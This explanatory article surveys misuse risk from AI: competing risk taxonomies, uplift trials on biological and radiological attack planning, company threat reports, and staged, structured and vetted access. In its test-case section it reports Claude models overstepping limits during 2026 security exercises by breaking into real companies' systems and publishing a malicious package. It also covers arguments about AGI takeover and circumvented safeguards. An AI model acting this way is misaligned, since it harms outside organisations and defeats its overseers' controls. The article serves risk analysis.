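# Misuse risk: the deliberate use of advanced AI to cause harm

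## What counts as misuse, and why is it treated as a main category of AI risk?

Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to cause harm. The harms range from fraud and blackmail to propaganda, cyberattacks and biological weapons. The perpetrators, usually called bad actors or "threat actors", may be lone individuals, criminal gangs or states. Intent distinguishes misuse from other AI risks. If a chatbot harms a patient by giving wrong medical advice, that is not misuse, because nobody meant to hurt the patient.

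AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that the same system can be used for good or harm. A model that writes working software, for example, can also write malicious software. Because a list of a model's capabilities is a poor guide to the danger it poses, researchers assess uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. The risk also depends heavily on who controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it and ban those who abuse it. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters (the "weights"), run them privately and modify them, and the developer cannot recall them.

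Besides misuse, the AI risk that gets the most attention is misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against what its developer intended. This can happen without a malicious user.

### Five classifications

The category took its present shape in February 2018 with *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), which criticized work on AI and society for focusing on unintended harms, such as algorithmic bias, and neglecting deliberate ones. The report defined malicious use loosely, as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It excluded indirect effects such as mass unemployment, as well as races in which well-meaning competitors cut corners on safety.

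They sorted the threats into three domains. Digital security covers automated hacking and tailored phishing messages, physical security covers attacks that use drones or target self-driving cars, and political security covers surveillance, propaganda and faked video. They predicted that existing threats would expand in all three domains, because AI makes attacks cheaper and so allows more attackers, more attacks and more targets. They also expected new threats, some from using AI for tasks that are impractical for humans and some from exploiting weaknesses in defenders' AI systems. They expected the typical attack to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

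The four recommendations, made more than four years before ChatGPT's release, are mostly about how researchers and officials should behave. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and should warn the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application. The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security. Experts from more fields should join the discussion.

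A year later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that dividing AI risk into misuse and accidents had become the prevailing approach, and that it missed a great deal. They define misuse more broadly than the 2018 definition, as people using AI unethically, with malice as the clearest case. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways. They argue that both categories cover only the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed, and that policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines, bans on obviously dangerous technology and punishment of culprits.

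Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system of 1914. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced states into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize and so helped to bring on the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call risks of this sort structural. Their rough test is whether the danger would have gone away if one person had behaved differently. If not, it makes more sense to look at the incentives that everybody faced. They meant this approach to complement the misuse perspective, and it applies to misuse too. When a fraudster exploits a hastily released model, whatever made the company hurry is also part of the cause.

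*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the research organization Center for AI Safety, puts structural causes in a separate category. It lists four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race between companies or nations, organizational risks such as accidents and leaks, and "rogue AIs" that escape control.

Their central point about malicious use is that when many people have access to a dangerous technology, one of them acting alone can cause a disaster. This also applies to people who mean well. If ten research teams could each release a powerful biology model and nine think it too risky, whether it gets released depends on the tenth, and nobody can undo the release if that team was wrong.

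"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" lists four hazards under malicious use: bioterrorism, the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents, mass-produced personalized disinformation, and the use of censorship and surveillance to concentrate power. There has already been a weak attempt at the second. A month after GPT-4's release, someone instructed an agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it got as far as looking up nuclear weapons and posting tweets.

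The remedies are:

- biosecurity, including tighter control of models with biological capabilities and better detection of outbreaks
- restricted access to dangerous models, with screening of customers and proof of minimal catastrophic risk before an open release
- research into detecting unusual behavior in ways that attackers cannot easily evade
- legal liability for developers of general-purpose AI

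The paper acknowledges a tension in restricting access to dangerous models. Doing so keeps them from terrorists but leaves a trusted few with exclusive control of powerful AI, which the paper also lists as a hazard.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes four areas of risk by who the adversary is. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who instructs the system to cause harm "against the intent of the developer". In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system itself. In mistakes, there is no adversary, and the system causes harm without knowing that it will. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organizations or systems, where no single one is at fault.

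Shah and colleagues chose this principle because it groups together harms that call for similar countermeasures, and it gives the best reason for treating misuse as a main category. Ordinary safety engineering copes fairly well with mistakes because no one is studying the safety procedures to find a way around them, as a bad actor would. The researchers therefore set aside mistakes and structural risks and focus on misuse and misalignment, the two areas with an adversary. They also state that the four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help steal its own weights, which would be both misuse and misalignment.

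The most official of the five documents is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), with an advisory panel that more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated. It has three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use comes in four kinds:

- AI-generated content and criminal activity, which takes in scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent
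- influence and manipulation
- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks

Loss of control over AI systems appears under malfunctions, next to unreliable answers and faulty code.

### Three test cases

The differences between the five schemes are easier to see in actual cases. The table applies the wording of each scheme to a criminal who uses a chatbot for extortion, security tests in 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude models entered real systems, and a government that uses its own model against dissidents.

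| Document | Extortion with a chatbot | Claude models in security tests | Government against dissidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Malicious use | Out of scope, as unintended harm | Malicious use (political security) |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident, possibly with structural causes | Misuse |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use, but far below catastrophe | Organizational risk or rogue AI | Malicious use |
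| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment or mistake | No area fits |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunction | Partly malicious use; no heading for surveillance |

Extortion gives little trouble. There is a victim, a culprit and a developer who would have forbidden it.

The security tests are harder to classify. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases of unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Testers had given the models a routine exercise, to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. They told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional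 target. To the affected organizations this may have looked just like a criminal break-in, but no person involved wanted to harm them, and it was not misuse under any of the five definitions.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its first account, published on July 30, treated the episodes as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to have taken the real internet for part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had instead found two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task. Researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points within the incident with stronger hints that its surroundings were real, and its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

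In DeepMind's terms, the case moved from mistake toward misalignment as the estimate of how much the model "knew" rose, which is an awkward basis for a classification. The distinction between misuse and the other categories was much more stable, and it helped identify a remedy. There was no malicious account to ban, but Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

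The definition of misuse used by Shah and colleagues leaves out some harm done by governments. They require misuse to go against the developer's intent, so a state that develops a model and uses it to identify and track its critics does not meet the definition. The case doesn't fit their other categories either. It isn't misalignment, because the system does what its developer wants, and nothing happens by mistake. Nor is it a structural risk as they define it, because a change in the government's behavior alone would prevent the harm. They present their definition as similar to the 2018 one by Brundage and colleagues, but that definition has no clause about the developer's intent, and Brundage and colleagues thought political threats most significant in authoritarian states. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly include such cases, distinguishing "top-down" misuse by governments and corporations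 from "bottom-up" misuse by citizens. The requirement used by Shah and colleagues can also exclude ordinary crime. If a gang trained its own model for extortion, the crime would not count as misuse, although the same crime committed against another developer's intent would.

The clause makes sense in DeepMind's plan, which covers what a developer can do, because a developer's safeguards cannot protect anyone from the developer. But a definition with that clause is wrong for a legislature or a public debate. A better definition of misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system, by any person or group, to cause harm.

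That still leaves the question of who decides what counts as harm, since a government will call its surveillance of dissidents law enforcement. Brundage and colleagues judge harm from the victim's point of view, which counts that surveillance as misuse but would also let a convicted fraudster claim that the software used to catch him was misused. Zwetsloot and Dafoe prefer the word "unethical", which works better in the fraudster's case but makes the definition depend on ethical judgment, a problem that no wording seems to avoid.

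### Krueger's objection

Some researchers would rather drop the split between accidents and misuse. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of the existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) is structural, like climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI negligently, because people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little risk to the world for a large personal benefit. He thinks neither word describes this negligence, because "accident" suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming, which excuses people who should have known better, and "misuse" suggests a supervillain. He objects mainly to presenting the two as a dichotomy, because readers then assume that any risk that isn't one must be the other.

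Rohin Shah, later the first author of DeepMind's classification, replied in the comments that the terms have the opposite connotations. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they still blame Boeing, whereas he thought "structural" sounds as if nobody in particular did wrong. Krueger granted that this was a good point and that there was a rhetorical case against his framing. He still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

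Shah has the stronger case on the word "accident", since official inquiries into accidents often assign blame. But Krueger is right that a two-way split between misuse and accident leaves out the executive who foresees a danger, does not want it to happen and goes ahead anyway. Adding a structural category helps only partly, because the harm may trace to one identifiable person who could have prevented it by deciding differently. None of this is a reason to reject misuse as one category among several. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, pointed out that newcomers who hear of catastrophe from AI tend to assume that some villain must have wanted it, even after repeated denials. Newcomers need a word for that scenario, if only so that others can explain that they mean a different one.

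### Misuse or misalignment first?

The most active dispute about misuse is whether it deserves more attention than misalignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case for misalignment in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On this view, if nobody can control a sufficiently powerful system, it hardly matters whether a terrorist or a conscientious laboratory switches it on, so keeping it out of the wrong hands solves little.

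The underlying argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) present it roughly as follows. Suppose an AGI has goals its designers did not intend. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so the AGI has a reason to acquire them. Human interference would get in the way, so it also has a reason to disempower humanity. By assumption it is capable of doing so, and therefore it probably will.

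The weakest premise is the step from "power is useful" to "the system will seek overwhelming power". Nathaniel Sharadin, a critic whom Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss, argues that extreme power need not serve a goal better than moderate power, and that seizing it has drawbacks. They answer that this fails for open-ended goals. More resources always help a system pursue "maximize pleasure", but at some point they stop helping it pursue "have fun tonight". They add that companies have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the argument credible but do not claim it has been established. They also concede that a misaligned system might be less inclined to take over if it had limited goals, or if it acted on a mix of habits instead of long-range plans.

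One argument for putting misuse first is that it is already happening. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports malicious operations the company disrupted in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud and surveillance. Catastrophic misalignment, by contrast, has never occurred. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), call it by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research may show as much. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, when the true answer was already either yes or no and further observation could settle it. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement made now can reveal whether it will happen.

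Citing "AI as Normal Technology" only for ranking misuse first leaves out part of its argument. The essay also holds that, if AI is a normal technology, slow, systemic harms such as inequality and the decline of the free press matter far more than any of the catastrophic risks, including misuse.

The argument from present misuse depends on the weak premise that small crimes are evidence about large ones. Swindlers do use chatbots, but that doesn't show that a chatbot could enable a novice to cause a pandemic. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to assess how far material obstacles still hold novices back, so by the essay's own test, that risk is speculative too.

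The incidents of 2026 also weaken the claim that misalignment can wait. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay relies on early testing to weed out any system that lacks common sense, long before it gets near consequential decisions. In those incidents, models broke into real companies during the tests, and Anthropic reports that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The models stuck to their assigned exercises throughout, so this was nothing like a takeover, but it does show that early testing can let such systems through. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea of classing some risks as "speculative" and giving them lower priority.

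Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that the risks of misuse and misalignment trade off against each other. A would-be dictator needs a system that reliably carries out long plans, so an aligned AGI would be more useful than a misaligned one. They stress that this tradeoff does not follow from the meaning of "alignment", because it depends on whose goals the system shares. If the system served everyone whose interests count, there would be nobody left to harm.

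Their argument is based instead on current methods. Developers commonly train a model on human ratings of its answers to make it helpful, honest and harmless. The first two qualities make it more useful to bad users as well as good ones, and only the training for harmlessness works against misuse. People with bad aims can also apply the same methods to their own models. In one such technique, constitutional AI, a model supplies the feedback. Its developers acknowledged that the technique makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

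The most doubtful premise is that the harmlessness part will keep failing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that users of today's chatbots keep getting around it and see no compelling reason to expect a fix, but this assumes that a hypothetical AGI will fail as present models have. Their argument is stronger where the bad actor is the developer, since whoever trains the model decides what it refuses. It therefore applies most strongly to states and companies, cases that DeepMind's definition of misuse leaves out.

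One can take both dangers seriously without ranking them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI* that takeover by misaligned AGI and misuse of aligned AGI rest on different assumptions, so doubts about one give little reason to dismiss the other. Some precautions, such as hardening critical infrastructure, help against both. The ranking matters most for decisions about who gets access to powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that keeping such AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but they oppose it because it concentrates power and deprives defenders of tools. They also acknowledge that the open releases they favor for resilience could make a superintelligence harder to control.

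## How much does AI add to what bad actors can do?

Criminals and spies used computers long before chatbots existed, and much dangerous knowledge has been on the web for years. A model that only repeats this knowledge adds little danger. Researchers therefore try to estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as web search or earlier models.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for doing so. They had open-weight models in mind, but the steps suit any model:

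1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how large the risk is without the model.
3. Establish which defenses already exist, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Gather evidence of what the model adds to the risk, given those defenses.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

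Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found six incomplete. The studies of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons had no evidence on the fourth step. The biological weapons study, for instance, had shown that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that might cause a pandemic, but the same information was available online. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that these studies could not show by themselves that open models had made society less safe, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

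In their two trial assessments, they judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open image models let non-experts make them on a laptop or phone and defenses were weak. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for that, defenders could use AI too, and nobody had documented an attacker using an open model this way.

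Conclusions like the second one go out of date quickly. By May 2026, Google's threat analysts had identified a criminal exploiting a previously unknown software flaw with code that the analysts believed AI had helped develop, according to *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, a post by a member of the team.

The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model makes an attack 1.4 times as likely to succeed as the previous one did. Each increase looks modest, but after four releases the attack is nearly four times as likely to succeed. A developer that compares each model only with the last one will miss this cumulative increase. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework leaves out the benefits of releasing a model, so it cannot settle the debate over open weights.

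### A worked example

Marginal risk is easy to exaggerate or dismiss, depending on which number one quotes. The table gives invented chances of success for a novice and a skilled attacker attempting an attack with four steps, all of which must succeed. AI helps both attackers with only the first step.

| Attacker (invented numbers) | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
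| Novice without AI | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Novice with AI | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 in 500 |
| Skilled attacker without AI | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 in 100 |
| Skilled attacker with AI | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 in 100 |

AI has made the novice's attack four times as likely to succeed, but the chance is still small, having risen by only 0.15 percentage points. More help with the first step would add little, because even certain success there would make the attack only five times as likely to succeed as it was without AI. Help with the third step, where the novice fails 19 times out of 20, could matter far more. AI has only doubled the skilled attacker's chance of success, but that is a rise of 6 percentage points, 40 times the novice's.

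The total number of successes also depends on how many people try. A thousand novices would have an average of 0.5 successes between them without AI and 2 with it. If AI also encouraged ten times as many people to try, the average would be 20.

The example oversimplifies by giving each attacker a single attempt at each step. A novice who could repeat the third step ten times would get through it about 40% of the time. An assistant could therefore also raise the risk just by making each attempt quicker.

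### Trials with novices

The first controlled trials found little evidence that AI helps people plan biological attacks. The research organization RAND (2024) assigned 15 teams to plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot running on a model from summer 2023. It found no significant difference in how viable their plans were. OpenAI (2024) ran a similar test with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. These results are now of historical interest, since the models were far weaker than today's.

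Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the others had only the internet. The novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that both groups had taken.

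An estimate of 4.16 is a large effect, and even the bottom of the interval is well above 1. The biggest gain on any single test was about fourfold, so 4.16 is probably the output of a statistical model and not a plain ratio of average scores. Ten people without scientific training took the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks, usually one each. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

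The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people were not using the models as effectively as they could, which suggests that the same models could have helped practiced users more. Safeguards did not hinder participants much, as 89.6% reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The models' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, were switched off. Participants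 received no training in the tasks.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. With just nine successes, this comparison was unlikely to detect any but a very large effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

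Given the data and the statistical model's assumptions, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying between those two numbers. That range includes both 1, which would mean that AI makes no difference, and 2, which would mean that it doubles the chance of success, so the trial is consistent with either. It doesn't prove that AI is no help, and the same statistical model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least somewhat. The trial is evidence against a fourfold improvement in the laboratory for novices using mid-2025 AI models.

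Zhang and colleagues may still be right about the fourfold improvement at the computer. Their novices had to find correct answers, whereas Hong's also had to keep cells alive and get equipment to work. In the worked example, AI can greatly help with the first step while the attack as a whole remains very unlikely. The details of the laboratory trial fit this explanation. People with AI first requested materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones about as often as the others did. More of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

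Poor manual skill will remain an obstacle for longer than the models' mistakes. Participants struggled with one task partly because the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and better models could fix that. AI helped most clearly with growing cells, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, which matters if an attacker can keep trying.

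A third trial is reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, most of them from Amazon. They asked people with little relevant training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Some planned with only the internet, some with a model that had not yet been released, and some first without the model and then with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

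The model sometimes gave instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological attacks. This suggests that the quality of a model's answers is not a reliable measure of uplift. A single result for all "weapons of mass destruction" would also have hidden the difference between radiological attacks and the other types.

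### Trials with experts

There is less evidence on experts, although they may matter more. They already have the manual skills that most of Hong's novices lacked, so they resemble the skilled attacker in the table, for whom a modest relative gain is a large absolute gain.

Developers report some expert trials in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. In trials described in the 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 33 PhD-level biologists wrote protocols for virology work and for catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. Even the best plans were not fully viable.

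These tests were again done on paper. By mid-2026 nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial with experts, so it is unknown how much AI helps them in practice, even though they are the group most likely to turn its help into a working weapon.

Anthropic has since released more capable models. In its September 2026 report on misuse, it wrote that tests had clearly shown its 2025 models to be well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer say this about its current models. The earlier negative results are therefore no longer very reassuring, though this is not a finding that the current models are dangerous.

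### What the companies have caught

Controlled trials measure how much AI could help bad actors. Companies' threat reports describe what bad actors did with AI, but there is no control group to show what they would have managed without it.

Anthropic's report covers December 2025 to August 2026. Its seven areas are cyber operations, fraud, surveillance, influence operations, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission.

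The most serious espionage case involves a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. It targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI at every stage. It stole the mailboxes of at least two drone-component makers and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. The group's members stepped in mainly to adjust the automated process.

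A state espionage group could presumably have carried out many of these thefts without AI. According to Anthropic, AI made the group faster at replacing tools that defenders had detected. Anthropic believes that less experienced attackers gained more. It reports that lone activists and loosely connected criminals ran campaigns against many victims, work that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. This is an informed judgment about what would have happened without AI, and the report includes no measurements to support it.

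AI's contribution is easier to estimate in fraud. It made an old deception cheap for a Chinese app studio, which used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personalities on dating apps. In two weeks, they talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. If a human writer could manage 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 170 writers working every day.

Misuse does not always succeed. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, but its test flight appears to have failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon.

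The five biology cases are the hardest to interpret. They involve working scientists whose research on viruses and toxins could serve either medicine or weapons. Several had links to state programs, and all five cases involved getting around Anthropic's regional restrictions. But Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, and misuse as defined here requires that intent. How much Claude helped varied. In one case Anthropic judged the help limited and mostly clerical, while in another Claude drafted an entire grant application in about an hour.

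Anthropic does not present these cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat. When it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That figure is more useful than another alarming anecdote because it gives some idea of how common the worrying cases are.

Google draws on a wider range of evidence. The September edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) uses investigations of break-ins at other organizations, tracking of known groups, and activity that Google's own defenses detected, according to the news site CyberInsider. In one case, described in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, a criminal took over an organization's cloud systems and, in less than six hours, used AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials.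 A group linked to China also ran a model on hijacked cloud systems during a campaign against American medical facilities, so its prompts may have gone unseen by any AI company.

These reports leave little doubt that serious attackers use AI and that some have handed much of their work to it, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Each developer can report only the abuse it detects on its own service. The reports may therefore make misuse look more sophisticated than it usually is, and miss much of it.

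Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which announced the company's November findings, also promotes a Google security product. The findings may still be true, but a company that sells protection has little reason to play down the threat.

Outsiders can check some cases better than others. In July, Microsoft had separately described one of the methods GTG-20006 used, which makes that case more credible. In the biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries to protect scientists who may have done nothing wrong. That is a good reason, but readers have to take Anthropic's word for what happened.

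### Has AI increased the number of attacks?

Even a perfectly accurate set of cases would not show whether AI has increased total harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, found it uncertain whether AI had raised the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks. Attacks had increased, but better detection might explain some of the increase, and other causes also contributed.

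The experts' answer differed by type of attack. They thought it very likely that AI had contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, where many groups were using it for tasks well within its abilities. They thought its contribution to the theft of data and passwords was limited and probably secondary to other causes, though some attackers would probably not have acted without it.

The report found no reported case of an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish, but that finding is now dated. In Google's six-hour case, a person supplied the instructions, and agents then ran the scanning and fixed problems without manual intervention. Google's November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". In the operations that Anthropic describes, people still choose the targets but do much less of the work.

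The best-known running count of AI incidents and hazards has also risen. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compiles it from news reports. According to World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the OECD recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, the 2026 total would be around 6,900, about 50% more than in 2025.

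Those figures cover every kind of AI incident, including malfunctions, and they rise when journalists take more interest. They cannot show how many cyberattacks took place, let alone how many would have happened without AI. The evidence from 2026 makes it much harder to argue that AI adds nothing to what attackers can do, but nobody has yet measured its effect on the total number of attacks.

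## Can dangerous capabilities be kept from bad actors?

AI researchers have traditionally shared their models and code freely. In the late 2010s, some began to ask whether they should withhold work that others could misuse. The resulting rules of thumb became known as publication norms.

The first prominent test was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It came in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI at first released only the smallest. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. It released the second size in May, the third in August and the largest in November. This approach, called staged release, lets a developer watch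 what people do with a weaker model before deciding whether to release a stronger one.

The delay produced some useful measurements. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three largest versions of GPT-2, and the average scores, from smallest to largest, were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The small final increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognized about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

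OpenAI found no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. Its staff had monitored online forums, where talk of misuse had declined by mid-May and came from people with little technical understanding. This is reassuring about amateurs but is little evidence about anyone else because, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge, such monitoring cannot reveal what a state or a sophisticated criminal group does in private.

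Withholding a model also works only until somebody else builds a similar one. Before OpenAI had finished releasing its model, students at Brown University published a similar one, partly to prove that they could. A withheld model can leak, too. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before publishing the weights, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) the weights leaked after 12 days.

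### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that the debate over what to publish had neglected a better option, which is to let people use a model in limited ways without giving them its weights. Anyone who has the weights can copy them and, with a suitable computer, run the model themselves. His main example was GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI offered through its own servers.

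Shevlane thinks that partial disclosure works for facts but not for dual-use technology. A hospital can reveal one part of a medical record and hide another, but no amount of information about a model enables only its good uses. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive replies, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, and then they could use it for anything. Holding back the larger versions of GPT-2 was similarly crude, since the smaller ones were worse at most tasks, not only at writing fake news.

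A developer that hosts its model can monitor users, ban abusers, limit how much each person uses the model, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI allowed some uses of GPT-3 (such as extracting keywords), banned others (such as spam), and judged the rest case by case. A developer must also stop users from copying or altering the model, because these controls would not apply to a copy.

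One objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies a great deal of power. Shevlane replies that open release doesn't really share that power, because it lets each person use a model but gives them no say over how others use it. He also doubts that wide availability favors the weak, since employees, for example, can't use workplace surveillance software on their bosses. For the public to have a say, governments or independent bodies must set the terms of access. This answer is fair in principle, but it depends on institutions that barely existed when he wrote.

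### Vetted access in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available (InfoQ, *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*, 2026). The model had already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits so that defenders could find and repair flaws early.

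OpenAI offered access more widely. In February it launched a program, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), that relaxes some restrictions for people who verify their identity. By April it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The most thoroughly vetted users could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from limiting what models can do to checking who uses them.

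The program addressed a complaint from defenders, many of whom found that the leading models often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August OpenAI split the program, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. One offers a general model with fewer restrictions on security work, and the other offers specialized models for more advanced research into software flaws.

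Wider access helps more defenders but gives the developer more people to vet and more accounts to protect. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a short list of users, but Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an unauthorized group had gained access in April and that one of its members worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

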